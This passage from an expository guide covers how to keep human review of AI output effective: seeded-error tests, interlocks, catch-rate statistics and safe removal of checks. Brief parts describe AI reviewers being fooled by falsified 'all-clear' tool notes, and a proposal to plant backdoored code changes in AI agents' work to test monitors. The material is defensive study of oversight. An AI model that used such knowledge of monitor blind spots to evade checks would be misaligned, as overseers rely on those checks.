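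A first answer is less useful against omissions, because two people can both fail to think of something. A team can instead ask the reviewer to name something the AI left out. Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, tried this at a software agency, where three teams planned the same website. The team that had to add risks to an AI's list recorded 86.7% of the risks that later materialised, compared with 78.6% for a team without AI and 36.4% for an AI plan that nobody reviewed. This is weak evidence, because there was only one team per method and the researchers designed the combined method after seeing how the other two teams had done on the same project.

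### Making errors cheap to find

People may skip a check because it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is why AI explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance. If an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a paragraph of reasons, reading the reasons takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so a person who wants to save effort will read neither.

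Five studies involving 731 people tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When the route was not drawn, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Drawing it made no difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

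Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same route, but the reader has to trace it square by square. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which supports the view that people weigh effort against reward. A manager can use both findings by making the check quicker and giving the checker a reason to care about the result.

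The researchers designed the mazes so that a wrong answer always produced a visible fault in the explanation, such as a path that crossed a wall. In real work, a wrong answer often comes with an explanation that has no visible fault. An explanation helps people check an answer only if it would look different when the answer was wrong, and a language model can give fluent, consistent reasons for booking a credit note as a bill.

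Teams can ask the AI for material that meets this condition. An invoice system can cut the delivered quantity and the billed quantity from the original documents and place them side by side, so that the clerk sees "40" next to "60". Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in its source, as it did in the fact-checking study, leaving the person to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. But these aids direct attention to whatever the AI selected as relevant. Comparing the quantities will not show the clerk that the same delivery was already on last week's invoice.

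### Adding a second person

People may check less when they know that someone else is checking too, so a second checker may not be an effective safeguard. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not flagged, and to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not reduce missed problems.

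*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of having a partner. Forty-six people did three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including monitoring an automatic process. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring it cross-checked it significantly less than those who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. This is social loafing, which may also explain the missed defects on the circuit boards. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), whose subtitle makes the point that two people see no more than one if everyone ignores what's there, examined the same problem in two further experiments.

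Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker. Suppose one person alone catches 80% of errors. Two people who search equally hard, and whose misses are independent, catch 96%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 55%, together they catch 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. The firm then pays two people to catch about as many errors as one would alone, and it probably believes they catch 96%.

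In the chemical-plant experiment, people who were told that the organisation would track their individual performance cross-checked significantly more than those who only knew they had a partner. A general appeal to responsibility may be too weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots anyway.

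Another remedy is to give each person a separate check. One clerk can compare quantities while another phones suppliers about changed bank accounts, so that each is solely responsible for finding one kind of error. When both must check the same thing, the second should work out the answer without seeing the first result, as the independent double check for nurses requires. Each then has to produce an answer rather than just sign.

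### AI checkers that accept an all-clear

An AI checker can share the first model's mistakes, and it can also defer to what another tool reports. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this deference with AI models that looked for security flaws in pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with that flaw repaired. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, supplied notes about which safety checks the code contained.

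Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes, either reporting a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The models could have tested either claim against the code they were given. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances.

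The likely reason is that an alarm prompts the model to search for the supposedly missing check, find it and reject the alarm, while an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking. In a small preliminary study, even true notes did harm when Liu and Gao presented them as a checklist. One model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without notes but only 5 or 6 with the checklist, because it called more functions safe after working through the listed points.

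Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably prevent overtrust. The most promising instruction improved results on the first set of functions but failed on a new one. Liu and Gao got better results by changing the structure of the check. They had the model test each note against the code in a separate request, then showed it the notes it had refuted before asking for a verdict. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. The study covers only C and C++ functions taken out of their programs, but the precaution is easy to take elsewhere. For example, if one AI reports that it has "checked the allergy list", the AI that reviews its work should receive the allergy list and not the report.

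People can take reassurance from an AI checker in the same way. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied a browser extension that has a second AI review each chatbot reply for problems such as invented facts or excessive confidence. The extension puts a coloured label under the reply and lets the user open an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users installed it for two weeks, with the labels hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

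Nearly all the users (44) said the tool made them more aware of possible harms. But they reported doing less of all five kinds of checking in the second week, including verifying important information elsewhere and checking cited sources. After statistical correction, only the decline in how often they looked for alternative viewpoints was clear (from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale). In the chat logs, users questioned or challenged 8.7% of problem replies when the label was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible, a difference that may be due to chance.

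The study had no control group, and its survey questions for the two weeks covered different periods, so the tool may not have caused the decline. Checking less could also be sensible if people were concentrating on the flagged replies. After the study, when they no longer had the tool, 26 of the 45 people said they verified more than they had before it.

The design is more concerning. The tool put a green label on replies in which it detected no problem, and one user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". In a test on 100 conversations, the reviewing AI agreed with the researchers only 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. An independent person agreed with them slightly less often (71%), so the task is partly a matter of opinion, but an all-clear from such a reviewer is weak evidence. The tool also flagged 44% of replies in the second week, although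 it rated fewer than 4% of all replies as high-risk. A workplace version could show only the high-risk warnings, drop the green label and state what the reviewer had not examined.

### Blocking the next step

Every design so far depends on someone paying attention. An interlock instead blocks the next action until a condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open. How well an interlock works depends on the condition. Anyone can get past a box marked "I have checked the dose" by ticking it, but it is harder to fill in a field for the patient's weight today without weighing the patient.

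Interlocks can change behaviour far more than warnings, but they also stop people who are right. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Prescribers dropped the second drug after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. But the trial ended early because the block delayed treatment that four patients needed.

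A team should therefore decide in advance who can override an interlock, how quickly, and what the override permits. Someone will eventually come to harm while waiting if overriding is too hard, but people will do it without thinking if it is too easy. The team should also test the interlock before relying on it, which nobody had done at Bedford.

### Handing the work back for a while

A team can also switch the AI off at intervals and have people do the task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). As in the 1993 cockpit experiment, participants had to notice when the automation missed an engine fault. All of them detected few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the gauges for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures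 than people whose automation had run throughout.

It also worked when the researchers handed the task back only to people who had been monitoring poorly, so a team may not need to interrupt everybody. The experiment covered three half-hour sessions, and it is unknown how often people would need a manual period over months of work. Work is slower and sometimes worse during manual periods. In the Berlin experiments, for example, students without the aid diagnosed fewer faults correctly. Manual periods are also easy to cancel in a busy week, so they need a fixed place in the schedule.

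The invoice clerk, for example, could process the first ten invoices every Monday without seeing the AI's proposals. This would keep her in practice and let the firm compare her results with the AI's, which it cannot do when she has read the proposals first.

### A check on AI-drafted drug orders

This invented example combines these choices. An AI on a hospital ward reads patients' notes and drafts 400 drug orders a day. Until now, a doctor has approved each one with a click.

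The pharmacy writes a list of orders that need a full check: blood thinners, insulin, strong opioids, potassium by drip, and any dose for a small child. The software matches orders to the list using the drug and the patient's date of birth, so the AI's assessment of the risk doesn't affect which orders get a full check. About 30 orders a day qualify. The doctor still signs the other 370, and ordinary software checks them for allergies and doses outside the normal range.

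One of the 30 is for enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner that doctors often give at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. The AI has found a weight of 84 kg in last year's notes and drafted a dose of 80 mg. The patient has been ill and now weighs 58 kg, so she should get about 60 mg.

The doctor enters a dose before seeing the draft. To help the doctor choose, the screen shows the reason for treatment and the patient's weight, latest kidney results and other drugs. This takes two minutes per order, or an hour a day across the ward. Doing the same for all 400 orders would take more than 13 hours.

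If the screen showed last year's weight, the doctor would also arrive at 80 mg, matching the AI's wrong dose. The first interlock prevents this by blocking any weight-based dose unless someone on the ward has weighed the patient within the last two days. If old weights cause a quarter of the AI's dosing errors, even a careful doctor's check could catch at most three quarters of the errors without this rule.

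The software then compares the doses, ignoring differences below 10%, which usually come from rounding to the nearest syringe size. Here the doses are 60 mg and 80 mg, so it shows both calculations side by side, "58 kg × 1 mg" and "84 kg × 1 mg", to make the difference in weight obvious. The doctor cannot resolve the disagreement by accepting the AI's dose. The order goes to a pharmacist, who sees both calculations without being told which is the AI's and makes the decision under her own name. If the AI is wrong on 3% of these orders and the doctor on 5%, she will get two or three of these disagreements a day.

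A second AI looks for what the doctor and the first AI might both have left out, such as another blood thinner the patient already takes. It works from the original record and does not receive the first AI's summary. It reports only conflicts, each with the line of the record that shows it, and never displays an all-clear message.

The last barrier is a hard stop at the drug cabinet, which will not release enoxaparin until the doses match or the pharmacist has decided. A patient with a dangerous clot may not be able to wait, so a doctor can override the stop by giving a reason, but only for one dose. The cabinet requires the patient's weight again before the next dose. Once a fortnight, the doctors also write every order for a few patients without drafts, which keeps them in practice at working out doses from scratch.

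The design still has a weak point at the scales. The cabinet opens if someone types 84 without weighing the patient, and on a busy night that is much faster than helping her out of bed. The hospital should connect the scales to the record so that nobody can enter a weight by hand without using the override.

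## Testing whether people still catch errors

The hospital in that example could not tell from its records whether the new checks worked. The log would show a dose from the doctor, a weight from the ward and a pharmacist's name beside each disagreement, even if a nurse had typed in last year's weight. To learn what share of errors its staff catch, the hospital needs errors it already knows about. It can create them by seeding, which means deliberately putting mistakes into the work to see whether the checker finds them.

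An approval log is no substitute for testing whether people catch errors, because a signature shows only that someone performed the step, even if the step was compulsory. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes literature-review software with mandatory human checkpoints, and warns that a checkpoint people accept without scrutiny gives only the appearance of oversight.

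*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to log how reviewers challenged the AI and what they considered. Such a log is harder to fill in without thinking than a box for initials, but a reviewer can still write "compared with order" under every item. The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is a form of seeding.

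### Asking people how well they check

Asking reviewers whether they can tell right output from wrong may overstate their ability to do so. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Each survey included the same four maths problems, which people could use ChatGPT to solve. The hardest was to find the most profitable plan under several constraints. In the third survey, 80.0% of respondents said they could prove their answer to this problem was correct, but only 47.8% had answered it correctly. Hümmer and colleagues treat this gap of 32 percentage points as evidence that people greatly overestimate their ability to verify.

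The study is too small to support that figure. Only 23 volunteers took part in the third survey, and 11 of them solved the problem, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 69%. Fewer people answered the question about proof, since 80.0% is not a possible share of 22 or 23 people. If we treat the two percentages as coming from separate groups of about 20, the gap between them could be anywhere from 5 to 60 points. This gap is also the largest of the twelve in the study, which gave four problems in each of three surveys. The next largest was 17 points, and in two cases more people were right than said they could prove it. One summary table also lists the share who solved the problem as 13.0% instead of 47.8%.

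The study also did not test whether people could check a solution. Someone who cannot find the most profitable plan may still notice that a proposed plan uses more material than the factory has. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only what people said about their ability to verify, and suggest that future studies ask people to find errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a defect were confident in their solution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes that confidence to generic checks, which people ran instead of producing evidence that could reveal the defect. Seeing the program run gave them some reason to feel sure, but it would have run with or without the defect. Even an honest, diligent reviewer can therefore misjudge how well they check.

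### Threat images at airports

Airports have seeded errors for years. Many use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, so that it can't hide a real threat.

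Projection gives airports a catch rate for each screener. Airports also hope it counteracts the prevalence effect, because screeners who would otherwise almost never see a bomb now see one regularly and get feedback each time.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck in which images they saw. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average.

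More projections help by a predictable amount. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Tripling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to about 0.88. The data fitted this formula well.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on projected images also did better on covert tests, and their odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in projection score. But screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. An earlier study by another group found a modest correlation between the two measures in one dataset and none in a second.

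It is less clear that projection makes screeners better. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but better training, experience or selection could explain the rise. So could familiarity with the images, since the airport was required to replace only some of them each year. No comparison group of screeners worked without projections. Wolfe's laboratory experiments are better evidence, though they did not test screeners at a checkpoint. They found that practice with common targets and feedback improved detection of rare ones.

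### Running a test

To find out which errors its invoice clerk still catches, the wholesaler should start with a list of real past mistakes. Some can come from the clerk's January log, but it contains only mistakes she caught, so a test based on it alone would overstate how well she catches errors. The wholesaler should add mistakes that others found later, such as a double payment that a supplier pointed out or a wrong account that an auditor noticed.

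The list should cover several kinds of error. For his financial briefs, Lijo used figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and transposed digits, all of which look normal on the page. The list should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. On an invoice, the equivalent might be a missing discount.

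Catch rates also depend on how hard the errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with subtle, clear and blatant errors, spread over several copies of each paper so that no copy contained implausibly many. The wholesaler could do the same and report the catch rate for each level separately. If the clerk catches every blatant error and no subtle ones, a 50% average won't show that difference.

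The firm then has to decide whether to alter real invoices or add fictional ones. Altering a real invoice risks delaying a genuine payment or sending the wrong amount. A fictional invoice is safer, and colleagues can inspect it beforehand for signs that it is fake. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large stock of items that represent what people are supposed to find. Some fictional invoices should contain no error, because a clerk who queries everything will catch every seeded mistake. Litvak did not measure such false alarms, and Buser and colleagues were unable to measure them.

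A seeded mistake should enter where the AI's own mistakes arise, so that it passes through every later check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do research and engineering. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across the agents' work and count those that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers found. If a company showed flaws only to the reviewers, it would miss the ones that the monitors never pass on. According to the paper, nobody has run or published such a test of these reviewers. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used paid outside testers instead.

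Before placing any seeded errors, the firm has to make sure it can remove them all. The wholesaler can give each fictional invoice a hidden number and have the payment system refuse invoices with those numbers. It should try out this block before the first test. Someone outside the invoice team should keep the list of numbers, choose at random when to place the invoices, and confirm every evening that all of them have been removed. If one is missing, no payments should go out until somebody finds it.

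The firm records each catch and each miss, along with the type of error, the time of day and the reason the clerk gave. A query about the delivery date doesn't count as catching a wrong bank account. The firm should give feedback quickly, while the clerk still remembers what she looked at. It should show her the document that would have revealed the error and tell her that the error was planted, or she may blame the AI for a mistake it did not make.

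### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the clerk catches 14 out of 14 errors. If her true catch rate were 80%, she would have a 4.4% chance of doing this (0.8 to the power of 14). Because that is below 5%, the firm can say with 95% confidence that her catch rate is above 80%. Catching 13 out of 13 would not quite be enough, because she would have a 5.5% chance of doing that at an 80% catch rate.

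| To show a catch rate above | Seeded errors needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The firm should fix the number in advance. If it keeps adding errors until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds.

When the clerk misses several seeded errors, a range for her catch rate is more useful than a minimum. If she catches 16 out of 20, her rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%, so she may be missing nearly half of the errors or hardly any. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, the firm would need about 80 seeded errors before the fall and 80 after it.

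Fourteen catches can show that one person is above a minimum, but an airport needs 100 projections for each screener because ranking screeners means measuring fairly small differences between them. A team of ten reviewers who each see two seeded errors can estimate the team's catch rate from all 20, but it learns almost nothing about any one reviewer.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are separate trials and resemble real errors. Fourteen invoices with the same wrong tax rate mostly test whether the clerk knows about that tax rate.

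With a measured catch rate, a team can also use its ordinary log to estimate how many errors occurred. If the clerk caught at least 80% of errors throughout, there were probably fewer than four wrong invoices among the 11,300 she approved without a correction, but there could have been as many as 15 if she caught only 20%. The finance manager needed this information before he abolished the check, and about a week of seeded errors could have provided much of it.

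### How often to test

Engineers also have to decide how often to test safety devices that rarely operate, such as the high-level switch at Buncefield. If faults appear at random, a fault stays hidden for half the interval between tests on average. For a device that develops λ faults a year and that engineers test every T years, the share of time it spends out of action is therefore roughly

λT / 2

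as long as faults are rare compared with tests. Suppose a reviewer's checking lapses once every two years on average and stays poor until a test reveals it. With a test every six months, the check is out of action about 12% of the time. With a monthly test, the figure is about 2%. A firm can choose the interval by deciding how long it could tolerate having no working check.

A switch usually either works or doesn't, so one test is enough, but a reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to 50% will still catch a single seeded error half the time. Each test of a reviewer therefore needs at least 14 seeded errors to establish a catch rate above 80%. If 3% of the clerk's 90 daily invoices are seeded errors, about the rate at Buser's airport, a test takes five or six working days. At 1%, it takes about three weeks.

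Attention can also fall within hours, as may have happened during long sessions of permission prompts. A test that places all its errors in the early morning will overestimate how many the clerk catches at five o'clock. The firm should spread the errors over the day and compare early results with late ones once it has enough of each. Extra tests make sense after a change that could affect checking, such as a new version of the AI, a new reviewer or a heavier workload. For the clerk, the obvious time for an extra test was the month after she took over the supplier complaints.

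### Cheaper warning signs

Seeding takes planning, and most teams already have data that might reveal a problem sooner.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | The reviewer no longer opens the source documents | Practice, easier items or a better screen layout |
| Fewer edits | The reviewer accepts drafts unread | Better drafts, or fewer changes of style that never concerned errors |
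| Fewer rejections | The reviewer approves by habit | A more accurate AI, or fewer disagreements about taste |
| Faster approvals late in a session | The reviewer is tired or bored | Harder items came first, or the fastest reviewers get through the most items |

These signs show more reliably that a check was skipped than that it was done. Eighty approvals in four minutes leave three seconds for each, too little to read an invoice, an order and a delivery note. Three minutes per item wouldn't prove that the clerk checked it, because the clerk may have been on the phone, and even people who open the right document can overlook an error in it. The signs also become less useful once they are targets. If a manager demands at least a minute per invoice, people will leave each invoice open for a minute whether or not they read it. A sudden change is safer to use as a reason to run a seeded test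 than as evidence against the reviewer.

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney also suggests having reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, then comparing those ratings with the reviewers' accuracy. This is a sensible use of self-ratings because high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign, but it works only for items whose right answer is known.

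Coney also recommends auditing AI outputs for errors that reviewers missed. An audit needs no fake items and finds real errors, but it is slow when errors are rare. If 0.5% of invoices are wrong and the clerk misses 80% of those, an auditor has to recheck about 250 approved invoices to find one missed error. At two minutes each, that takes more than eight hours.

### Objections and safeguards

Reviewers may recognise seeded errors, and the results then overstate how well they catch real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some projected threats look artificial. In an earlier survey, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. It helps to use past failures and to retire items that everyone catches. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more images, especially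 easy ones, when the average score approaches 90%. A team can also run an occasional covert test from outside. For example, an auditor could email the clerk a forged request to change a supplier's bank account.

It is more dangerous for the clerk to mistake a real fraud for a test than to recognize a test as one. The firm should therefore require the same response to every suspicious invoice and tell her an item was fake only after she has stopped the payment and reported it.

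Another objection is that seeding raises attention only for a while, and the Berlin sessions were too short to rule this out. A low, steady rate of seeding is a better safeguard than an annual campaign, because people never know that the test is over. The firm's measured catch rate applies only while seeding continues, because the seeded errors make mistakes more common. If the firm stops seeding, it should not keep quoting the old figure. The seeded errors also need to vary, because Bahner's students checked more carefully only for the kind of failure they had experienced.

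Staff may feel that the tests are a trap, so the employer can announce the programme in advance, explain how it works and keep only the timing secret. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a firm with 20 results per person has too little data to justify doing so. Coney suggests sharing results anonymously with the whole team. If most reviewers miss the same error, the cause is probably the screen, the workload or the training, and the firm should change that first.

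The worst outcome is that a seeded error escapes and does the harm the check exists to prevent. A payment system can block a fictional invoice, and a developer can test a flawed code change in a copy disconnected from the live product. If the team cannot guarantee that a seeded error will be removed, it should not seed live work. A hospital, for example, should never put a false dose into a real patient's order. It can run the test on fictional patients in a training copy of the prescribing system, but the doctors will know this and will probably be more careful there than on the ward at night.

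## Deciding whether to remove, replace or restore a check

Suppose a seeded test shows that a reviewer catches one error in ten. Her team could remove the check, repair it, automate it or keep it for a sample of the work. The catch rate alone is not enough to decide, because even a poor check may be the only protection against a very large loss. If one item in 10,000 contains an error that costs €1 million, this reviewer still saves the firm an average of €10 per item she reviews.

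### The dispute over hollow checks

A check is hollow when people carry it out but seldom catch the errors it is meant to catch. Those who want to remove hollow checks argue that these checks delay work and falsely reassure everyone else. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports Brandwine's argument and Amazon's alternative, which is to give each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and automatic limits, and to keep a named person responsible for whatever it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and would profit if its customers dropped manual approval. He also cites a warning from IBM that human approval can amount to "liability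 laundering", presumably because reviewers take the blame for errors that the process gave them little chance of catching.

There is good evidence that routine approval can catch very little. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the double checks at the children's hospital took hundreds of hours without a clear effect on errors. Buncefield supports the point about false assurance, since people there neglected each safeguard partly because they were counting on the other. There is less evidence for Brandwine's alternative. Making someone responsible for an agent gives them a reason to set it up carefully, but it does not detect errors. In the simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. A firm would have to rely mainly on the automatic limits to stop errors, so it should test them before it drops the approvals.

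People who want to keep human checks argue that a person can notice a failure nobody foresaw and can take over when the machine stops working. A seeded test includes only errors that somebody thought of, so it may undervalue a clerk who phones a supplier because something looks odd. Anthropic's test of its classifier included real overreaching actions, some of which were on record only because an employee had refused them. But most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI was failing.

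The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors is some evidence that people become less able to take over. Ford's hiring also suggests that experience is hard to replace. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly believed that AI could replace experienced workers. Ford later came first in JD Power's quality ranking, though the ranking doesn't measure how much the engineers contributed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, puts more weight on mentoring younger workers and getting more out of AI. The Ford case concerns expertise in general rather than restoring a particular sign-off.

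Human checks catch errors and maintain skills only if people do them attentively. A clerk who looks only at the colour of a row will not notice a strange account number, and she isn't practising the comparison she would have to make if the software failed. These benefits are therefore a reason to repair a cursory check or schedule manual work, but a weak reason to leave the check as it is. Removing the check is easiest to justify when something else already catches the serious errors.

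### How to remove a check

Before removing a step, the team should write down the harms it prevents, since there may be several. When the invoice clerk compares three documents, she keeps the firm from paying for missing goods, paying twice or paying a fraudster. Software might prevent one of these harms but not the others. If nobody knows what the step is for, the team should find out before changing it. The contractor at Buncefield left off a padlock because it did not know what the padlock was for.

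The team then has to find out who else relies on the step. A warehouse may learn about short deliveries only from the clerk's queries, and an outside auditor may examine fewer payments because the firm has told him that a person reviews them all. It helps to ask each of them what they would do differently without the check. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car, for instance, looks worse when considered together with its separate decision to limit the software's braking.

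The next step is to measure the catch rate for each harm separately, using seeded errors. The proposed replacement should be tested on the same errors. Otherwise the team may compare a measured rate of 60% for the clerk with a vendor's claim of 99% for the software.

The team should then run the new arrangement alongside the old one, in one of two ways. Both arrangements can check every item, so that the old check still protects the firm while the team counts what each one misses. But people may check less carefully when they know that software is checking too. Alternatively, the team can assign each item at random to one arrangement or the other. This shows how people behave under the new arrangement, including whether they become less careful, but some errors will escape, so it suits errors that the firm can tolerate.

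The first checks a team actually removes should be ones where mistakes can be reversed. A regular supplier who is paid twice will usually credit the extra payment against the next bill, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be gone within hours. The trial also has to last long enough for errors to surface. If duplicate payments come to light on suppliers' monthly statements, two weeks without a reported error is too short to show that removing the check was safe.

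Finally, the team should decide before removing a check which results would lead them to restore it, because afterwards they can always find a reason to treat each bad result as an exception. The evidence must come from another source, such as supplier statements, customer complaints or an audited sample, since the removed check will no longer log anything. Someone needs the authority to restore the check without a long debate, and the firm needs people who still know how to perform it.

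### Management of change

The law requires a version of this procedure in chemical plants, where engineers call it management of change. In the United States, the workplace-safety regulator OSHA requires employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changing a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before any change, the employer must address five matters, which are also easy to apply in an office.

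| OSHA's requirement | What it would mean for the invoice check |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Results of the seeded test and the parallel run |
| Impact on safety and health | Which errors will now escape, and who will bear the loss |
| Changes to operating procedures | What the clerk, the warehouse and the auditor will do instead |
| Necessary time period | How long the trial lasts and when it ends |
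| Authorisation | Who may approve the removal |

The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts and update the written procedures. If the finance manager had filled in such a form, the only technical basis he could have entered was an empty log.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for one that meets the same specification. A team should treat a new version of an AI model as a change until a test shows otherwise, because even if it does the same job on the same screen, it can make mistakes on different documents than the old version did.

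According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organisational change means that employers may also have to review reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions in the same way. When the manager gave the clerk the supplier complaints, he didn't formally change the invoice check, but he took away much of the time she needed for it. A review of the staffing change could have revealed the problem months before anyone proposed abolishing the check.

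Management of change covers only changes that somebody proposes, so it does not stop procedural drift. For that, OSHA separately requires employers to certify, at least every three years, that they have verified that their procedures are adequate and being followed. An auditor who looked only at signatures would still miss a check that people sign off without really doing it.

OSHA also requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. A team working with AI could likewise investigate every serious error that its check catches. Each catch shows that the check worked and what would have happened without it.

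### A tested removal in Swedish breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI replaced the second radiologist for most of the women in one group. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the trial's final report.

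After taking each woman's images, the imaging system randomly assigned her to AI-supported or standard reading. The women did not know which they had received, but the radiologists did. Randomly assigning more than 105,000 women makes the two groups very similar in age, health and everything else that affects cancer, so a difference in results can be attributed to how radiologists read the images.

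The 44% cut in workload means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly nine in ten women had a single human reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If a radiologist misses a cancer and there is no second reader to catch it, the screening records look normal, but the cancer may appear as a lump a year later. The trial's measure of failure therefore did not depend on the reader it had removed.

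Sensitivity combines the first two rows of the table. It is the share of all these cancers that screening found, or 6.4 out of 7.95 with AI. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, and the specificity figures show that the extra detection did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the standard rate, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper end was just inside the margin. Per 100,000 women, that interval runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more. The trial thus showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

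The trial also included a planned safety analysis partway through. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, which was enough to show that detection had not declined. A firm can plan a similar early analysis in its own trial.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening or later, and a few might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

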